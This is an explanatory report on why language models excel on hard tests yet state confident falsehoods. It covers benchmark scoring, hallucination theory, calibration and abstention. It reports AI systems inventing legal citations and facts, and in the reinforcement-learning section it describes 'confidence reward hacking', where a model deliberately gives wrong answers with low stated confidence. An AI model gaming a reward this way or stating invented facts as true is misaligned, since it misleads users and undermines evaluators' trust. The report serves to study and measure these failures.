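# Why AI systems excel at hard tests yet state falsehoods, and what this means for measurement and regulation

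## The two kinds of report and why they seem to conflict

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some reports describe them doing work at or beyond the limit of human expertise. Others describe them making things up or getting questions wrong that most people would answer easily. The two kinds of report are hard to reconcile, and both have kept coming as the systems improved. In November 2026, two striking examples appeared within a week.

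On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which bear on how often prime numbers occur. Mathematicians had long assumed it was true, but nobody could prove it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On 21 November the communities around Lean and Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the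 right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, presents a set of elementary questions that leading models still get wrong. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Models from several companies get both wrong.

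### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he deserved. After "he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. To write an answer, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers.

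The probabilities depend on adjustable values called parameters. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. Developers set these values in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they feed the model web pages, books and transcripts with the next word hidden, and a separate program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over a vast body of text gives the model grammar, style and a great deal of information about the world. But pretraining rewards a close match to text, and a false sentence can look exactly like a true one of the same type.

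In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on conversations, instructions, computer programs and reasoning problems. They also pay people to choose the best of several responses from the model, and they use those choices to adjust it again. The aim is to make the system useful, accurate and safe, which includes reducing false statements.

Developers mostly rely on benchmarks to find out how well all this has worked. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, has more than eight thousand school-level arithmetic word problems, while FrontierMath ranges from undergraduate exercises to research problems. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The Riemann proof is a different sort of evidence, since no answer key existed for it.

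### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT gave a term from statistics, Claude named an investment fund traded on the New York exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and nothing in their wording would have warned a reader.

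The chatbots could have abstained, that is, said they did not know or declined to answer. A careful human assistant would probably have done so with PGGB. But the ordinary accuracy score counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right, so it matters whether its confidence can be trusted. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecast. If a calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. Calibration is different from knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

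A chatbot can fail on both counts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at the company. Even without knowing his birthday, one can tell that full confidence in each date was unjustified, because at most one could be correct.

The word "hallucination" fits the coffee-mug error less well. The picture contained the information needed for the right answer, whereas the chatbots had to produce a meaning for PGGB from what they had learned in training. The two failures may well have different causes, though popular accounts tend to treat them as the same.

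### An earlier pair, from 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, had tested the model on the Uniform Bar Exam, where it scored 297. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* noted that this was well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

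Later estimates of the percentile were lower. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the comparison group came from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score significantly lower than test-takers in general. Tech Brew (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored at the 69th percentile against a July group. Martínez estimated that it scored at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays against first-time test-takers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected his conclusion.

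A percentile compares a score with other people's scores, so a better comparison group can change the percentile a lot without changing the score. GPT-4's score of 297 would have passed everywhere the exam is used. The correction weakened the headline claim that GPT-4 had beaten nine out of ten aspiring lawyers.

The other half of the pair began in the same month, when Roberto Mata's lawyers filed a brief on 1 March 2023 in his lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. The brief cited earlier court decisions, and Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find seven of them. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had done his research with ChatGPT, which had invented the cases.

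Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) examines one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The fake decision named real judges and used the docket number of a different case. It began as a claim over the death of one man named Varghese, then became a complaint by another who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It also cited other decisions that did not exist. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", though he acknowledged that the fake opinions had some of the surface traits of real ones. He punished the lawyers chiefly for standing by the cases after the court had questioned them. Other courts have since dealt with similar invented citations.

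Schwartz had searched for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it. He testified that he had supposed ChatGPT was getting the case from somewhere, and that perhaps it was unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. That assumption would have been fairly sensible if a human colleague had given him the case. A junior lawyer who hands over a case with a court, a date, a docket number and three named judges has nearly always read it somewhere, and the only other explanation is deliberate fraud.

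Schwartz's brief was filed before OpenAI released GPT-4, so its made-up citations came from an earlier model than the one that passed the bar exam, though people often tell the two stories as if they involved the same model. The tasks also differed. The bar exam tests legal rules through multiple-choice questions and written answers, and a candidate can pass without finding a published decision. GPT-4 could also invent citations, so people could have drawn the same contrast using GPT-4 alone. Still, the popular version shows how readily people move from a result on one task to an expectation about another.

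### What each report claims

"It can do X" and "it fails at Y" are different kinds of statement and need different kinds of evidence, even though they look like opposite verdicts on the same thing.

"It can do X" means that success is possible. One genuine success establishes the claim, however much help the system had, and failures elsewhere do not refute it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises press accounts in which Alpöge's result took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. The same accounts contrast this with several hundred mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. "AI can prove new theorems" is true in both cases. This report uses "capability" for what a system can do under favourable conditions.

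"It fails at Y" usually means that someone gave the system a set of tasks and counted how often it failed. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses the example of Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.40. The quality of this estimate depends on the problems chosen and the standard used to judge the plans. From here on, "reliability" means how consistently a system does something across repeated attempts and small changes of wording or setting.

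The Blocksworld figure supports both kinds of report. GPT-4 can plan in Blocksworld, as its 40 valid plans show, but it fails more often than it succeeds. Those two statements are compatible even though they concern the same puzzle, so there is little reason to see a contradiction when one report concerns number theory and the other coffee mugs.

In symbols, write p(X) for the chance that a system succeeds at task X under some stated conditions. The first claim says that p(X) is greater than 0. The second says that p(Y) is less than 1, ideally with a figure attached. These two can clash only with the help of a further premise:

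*If a system can succeed at a task, then it will almost always succeed at any task that people find easier.*

If we assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, then a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be able to count mugs, and a miscount means that one of the reports must be mistaken or misleading. Without that assumption, both reports can be true.

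Some reports of failure don't measure how often a model fails. A screenshot of a chatbot's blunder shows only that failure is possible. The mug question's place on Kelly and colleagues' list is similar evidence, because they kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Its inclusion doesn't show how often a given model misses it, which someone would have to measure by asking that model the question many times.

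### Why the premise is so tempting

The premise holds fairly well for people. The Yale Review's essay observes that one human skill can often predict similar ones, and that this does not carry over to AI. Part of the reason is presumably how people learn. They learn to count before they study analytic number theory, and they normally keep the earlier skills. There are exceptions, since a tired mathematician can add up a restaurant bill wrongly, but the tendency is strong enough that whole professions rely on it. For example, a bar exam tests a few days' work and qualifies people for decades of legal practice.

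Exams designed for people also depend on assumptions about the candidate, including that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A language model may break that assumption, and then we could learn much less about the model from its score than we would about a law graduate from the same score.

There is no strong reason to expect language models to find the same tasks hard that people do, since they did not learn to count objects before they learned algebra. Roboticists noticed decades ago that adult reasoning can be easier to reproduce in machines than a small child's perception, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Researchers now call the uneven abilities of language models "jagged". Williams raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

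Simple errors don't affect the correctness of a finished product, but they can badly weaken a forecast based on a test. A sceptic might argue that a system that really understood numbers could not miscount a handful of mugs, so the miscount casts doubt on the impressive result too. This argument has no force against the Riemann proof, because checking programs have settled whether the proof is correct, and Claude's mistake over a photograph can't change that. It has considerable force against GPT-4's bar exam result. People cared about the score mainly because they took it as a sign of how the model would handle legal work, and an invented citation is direct evidence about legal work.

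The two kinds of report contradict each other only if success on hard tasks guarantees success on easy ones. If it doesn't, people need another way to find out what a system will do on their own task.

The two kinds of report could differ for several reasons. Training itself may produce confident falsehoods, and scoring may reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, or its abilities may vary from task to task. The tests may be poor measures of the abilities they are named after. Finally, a model may get its best results under conditions that differ from those in which most people use it.

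## How training and grading produce confident falsehoods

The chatbots that invented meanings for PGGB came from companies that work hard to make their models truthful, so an explanation has to cover both why a model makes up such an answer and why later training doesn't stop it. Kalai and colleagues give the fullest account in a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors, and that developers then undo part of their own corrective work because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. They support the first claim with theorems and the second with simple arithmetic, plus an assumption about how strongly test scores influence developers.

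### From judging a statement to writing one

The theorems start from the task of labeling statements valid or invalid. Half of the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are drawn at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task because it gives every text a probability. We label a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold, and invalid otherwise. The threshold in the proof is 1/*e*, where *e* is the number of plausible falsehoods.

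A model that wrote only true statements would give them high probabilities and give falsehoods almost none, so it would sort the pile well. A model that sorts the pile badly must therefore write some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that it writes them at roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels the pile, or more. In symbols:

*g* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*e* − δ

Here *g* is the chance that a text the model writes is an error, *m* is the share of the pile it mislabels, and *v* is the number of valid texts. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

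The factor of two comes from the make-up of the pile. If the model accepts a falsehood, it writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/*e*. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2*e*) of the pile, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to *g* as to *m*. If the model rejects some true statements, each has a probability of at most 1/*e*, so together they make up at most *v*/*e* of what the model writes. But pretraining pushes the model to produce low-probability text about as often as such text occurs in the training data. Errors make up the rest of that low-probability text.

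In an extreme case, a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model correctly rejects all the false dates but also rejects the true one, so it mislabels half the pile. Both shares above the threshold are zero, so δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

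Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would bring the model's output closer to the training text, which is what pretraining does. The theorem assumes very little else about the model. According to OpenAI's 2025 preprint, the analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and it also covers models that reason at length or search for documents.

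### Birthdays and capital cities

The formula predicts more errors when the sorting is harder. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, so a well-trained model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, however many it has seen.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

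Facts the model has seen only once matter because they help estimate how many it has never seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if a large share of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many other birthdays are probably missing from it.

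The full version has correction terms. With *s* for the share of one-off facts and *N* for the number of training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

*s* − 2/*e* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, 2/*e* is about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the next term subtracts another 1.5 points, so 20% becomes roughly 18%. With only a million examples, that term is about 12 points and the guarantee is much weaker. The rule of thumb "20% seen once, 20% wrong" therefore suits very large training sets. The theorem also shows that one calibrated procedure has an error rate close to this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

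Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so practically none of them are one-off facts, and the formula's minimum error rate for them is about zero. Models could still get capitals wrong for other reasons, but in practice they rarely do.

Books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in several places, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest another cause, that the model is a poor fit for the task. A plain database of titles, filled from the same text, would be more reliable. They illustrate the problem with a type of program from the 1980s that predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a program uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow.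 If the two cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Current models have a milder form of this problem when counting letters, because they process text in chunks called tokens, which usually span several letters.

### What happens inside the model

The theorems set a minimum error rate but don't explain how a model produces a particular falsehood. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have partly explained this. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews their research and describes a "default refusal" circuit, a set of internal signals that pushes the model to decline to answer. Other signals, which mark a name or topic as familiar, switch this circuit off and let the model answer. The model hallucinates when these signals switch the circuit off by mistake.

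Researchers found this circuit in 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiarity signals suppressed the refusal and the model answered correctly. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppressed the refusal and the model declined to answer. But when the researchers strengthened the familiarity signals for Batkin, the model named a more or less random sport.

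The researchers saw something similar without tampering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. The researchers often had to strengthen the signals well beyond their natural level to get clear effects, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

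Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported using related signals to make a model refuse questions about things it recognised and invent details about things it did not. They located the signals with tools trained on the base model, the version that has only been through pretraining. The same signals controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

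A model can answer a question even when it contains signs that it shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced the first word of its response, they compared its score for the best opening of an answer with its score for the best opening of an admission of ignorance. On questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text, the opening of an answer still scored higher 27% of the time, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

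A model processes text in a series of layers. The components that favour answering acted mostly in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted mainly near the end and were often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the abstaining components reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless refusals from 32% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues got better results with a small separate program that read the same components and decided whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the models themselves and cut needless refusals to 12.7%. So the models contained useful information about whether to answer, but their own decisions reflected it poorly. The same approach also improved decisions in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. But the research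 covers only questions that can't be answered, which leaves out ordinary mistakes such as giving a wrong birthday.

Models also differ in how readily they abstain. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on people's names. Some models often said they did not know the person, while others produced a confident biography every time.

A model may also contain a fact and fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage that leads up to the fact and checking whether it could complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to answer where the band Oasis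 played its first show, but not which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model got all four questions right more often than not.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, against 85% of the popular ones. Questions in the reverse direction were also harder, except when the model could choose from several options.

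Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. This is a bit surprising, because a question about where a band first played leaves nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues compare the initial failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The birthday example concerns facts missing from the model, whereas failures to recall stored facts accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on this test. The two findings are compatible, since the theorem gives only a minimum and Wikipedia favours well-documented facts. But they suggest different remedies, because more training text can't help much with a fact the model has already stored.

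Models sometimes get a question wrong even when they can recall the facts it depends on. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one illustration, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because so much text links him with relativity. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of the errors, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the decisive facts. Hu and colleagues attribute this to strong associations from training that override the information in the question. Their explanation fits the pattern of errors, but they inferred it from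 the models' answers without examining the models' internal workings.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces hallucination. Their explanation for why the problem persists concerns how developers mark the results.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering has the higher average score whenever *p* is above zero. This holds even for a blind guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

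Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that feature on popular leaderboards. Only WildBench gave even a little credit for expressing uncertainty. Its scoring instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A response that admits ignorance could therefore score lower than one that is partly made up.

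Accuracy scores can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. So o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it abstained more often.

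The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how far it explains the behaviour of real models. That depends on how much weight developers give accuracy scores when they choose between versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and finished models, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though its cautious answering lowers its score on this kind of test.

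### What a penalty changes

Many human exams discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers, and the same can work for models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

if it answers. This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, which means that the model should answer only if

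*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A penalty of zero is ordinary accuracy scoring, under which any guess that could be right has a higher average score than abstaining.

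A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalties should be stated in the question, which they call an "open rubric". People guess more in an exam than when a friend asks for directions, because they know the situation. A model given only the question may have no information about whether an error would matter little, as in a pub quiz, or a lot, as with a lift's weight limit. With the rubric in the prompt, one benchmark can test whether the model adjusts to different stakes.

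To test this, they asked whether different ways of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. This catches many made-up answers, since a model that makes up a date will often make up a different one next time. They tested the method on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the open-rubric runs, they told the models that abstaining would earn 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points, which corresponds to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

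The table gives the average score per question without the method and then with it.

| Model | No rubric stated, no penalty | No rubric stated, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
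| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of results shows the usual accuracy score, which the method lowered for every model. But the method prevented many more wrong answers than it lost right ones. The first two columns together imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the drop of about 30 points in wrong answers.

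With a penalty of 1, the method improved every model's score, even when the question did not mention the penalty. So changing the marking would be enough to reverse the incentive, even without stating the rubric. Stating it adds control over how often models abstain. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had been declining many questions, went from 37% to 46% accuracy when the instructions told it always to give its best guess.

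When the stated rubric has no penalty, abstaining makes no sense, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains of one or two points in that rubric's column come from having a second try and don't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

With the rubric stated and a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions had told it to answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%. To abstain at the right times, a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of that chance as well as a stated penalty.

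### Reinforcement learning and overconfidence

A model's estimate of how likely it is to be right can get worse in a later stage of training. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so here right-or-wrong marking is part of the training itself. This reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

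Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way. Its average accuracy on five sets of competition-style mathematics problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. On one of those sets, its average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own responses, rose from 0.88 to more than 0.98. Overconfidence, which they measured by how far confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 over the five sets.

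Other measures from the same experiment improved, so this training does not always make calibration worse. The standard measure of calibration error, which counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose towards the model's high confidence. When the model stated its confidence in words, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same model on mathematics and found that the effect on calibration depended on the task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics problems similar to the training material, but rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on other tasks, which included factual questions. Its accuracy on those other tasks also fell, from 51% to 47%. The decline on other tasks is the more worrying result for hallucination, because people ask chatbots about many things that have no automatic checker.

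To decide when to abstain, a model most needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, as the forecaster who says 30% every day shows. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found that the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones declined steadily during training while accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues also found that the probability of a model stating higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one fell from 0.61 before training to 0.53 after it, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

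An obvious remedy is to reward good calibration as well as correct answers, but rewarding calibration alone can encourage wrong answers. Suppose a model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and is rewarded only by the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, which gives −(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, its best option is to state 0.6, for an expected reward of −0.24. It can get an expected reward close to 0 by instead giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong and stating a confidence near zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen on practical datasets.

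Adding one point for each correct answer solves the problem. A model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being correct then has an expected score of *p*², which grows as its answers improve, so the scheme rewards both better answers and honest confidence. It is closely related to the penalties described above. Tan and colleagues proved that averaging the penalised quiz over many thresholds can produce safe rewards. Giving low thresholds more weight than high ones produces the Brier score plus a point for each correct answer.

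Even a sound reward can lower accuracy, because the aims of accuracy and calibrated confidence can conflict. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, training with the Brier score plus a point cut overconfidence to 0.128 but reached only 56.5% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for ordinary training. They propose having the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence figure, and using a separate reward to adjust each part. This brought accuracy to 60.8% and overconfidence down to 0.126. Lee and Lee have the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer, and reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks to 0.17 with no loss of accuracy there. Wang and colleagues give extra weight to cases where the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. All three groups used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is still unclear how well their methods would work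 on the largest ones.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean fewer falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Someone still has to decide what the model should do when its confidence is low.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorems imply that a language model will hallucinate if it is calibrated, which here means that its output matches the training text in the way δ measures. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but its output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is large and the theorems' conclusion doesn't apply. Some people overlook this condition and take the theorems to mean that language models will always hallucinate, a reading encouraged by the title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*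 (2023).

Post-training can break that match, and Kalai and colleagues think it should. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure would depart from the training text, yet its confidence in the answers it does give could still be accurate. No amount of training can remove all ignorance. Some birthdays, for example, are not recorded anywhere, so a model can only guess them or abstain. A model that always answers will therefore inevitably make some mistakes, but the theorems do not rule out a model that sometimes abstains.

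Another objection is that the mathematics describes an artificial setting. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the 2023 framework, notes that the earlier framework has no independent notion of truth. By its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2023 framework also left out prompts, although nearly everyone who uses a chatbot starts by asking it something.

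The 2026 paper deals with some of this by covering prompts and abstentions, and by separating valid statements from errors without defining truth as whatever is in the training text. It still assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single correct wording, and that the training examples resemble the questions users will ask. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic. They expect, but don't prove, that error rates will be higher where such assumptions fail, which seems reasonable for errors in the training text. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between one-off facts and hallucination. The theorems are best taken as explaining which facts models tend to get wrong. They can't predict the error rate of a finished chatbot, which has been through post-training and may be able to search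 the web.

### The price of saying "I don't know"

The most practical objection is that a model that often abstains may be of little use. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions, and many people would stop using an assistant like that. Whether its caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

By a rough calculation from the SimpleQA figures, if a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, o4-mini is the better choice only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.08 points. That might hold for someone who wants ideas and will check them all. For most other purposes, GPT-5-mini comes out ahead. But abstentions should arguably lose points too, since the user has to look elsewhere or go without an answer. If a wrong answer loses a full point, o4-mini becomes the better choice once an abstention loses more than about 0.85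 points, which means that getting no answer would have to be nearly as bad as being misled. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and too much caution would do more harm on everyday questions, where models are right far more often.

Kalai and colleagues reply that no single level of caution suits everyone, so they want the prompt to state the stakes. They admit that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose won't specify the penalty for a wrong answer. The model, or the company that runs it, has to judge the stakes from the question, and an open-rubric test doesn't measure that ability. Their scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. People can also hedge, as in "I think it was in March, but check", which gives the listener something to go on without claiming too much.

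## What a hallucination rate counts

GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 21% of the SimpleQA questions, and to 57% of those it attempted. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 25% wrongly and abstained on the rest. All three figures come from the same set of answers, and a headline writer could call any of them the model's hallucination rate.

For o4-mini, which rarely abstained, the same three calculations give 77%, 79% and 97%. It does worse than GPT-5-mini on all three, but the gap is 22 points when errors are divided by answers given and 72 points when they are divided by questions not answered correctly.

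### How AA-Omniscience works

Many of the hallucination rates in the news since late 2025 are calculated out of only the questions a model did not get right. They come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or reworded ambiguous ones. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers, and the researchers tested them on leading models to check their difficulty.

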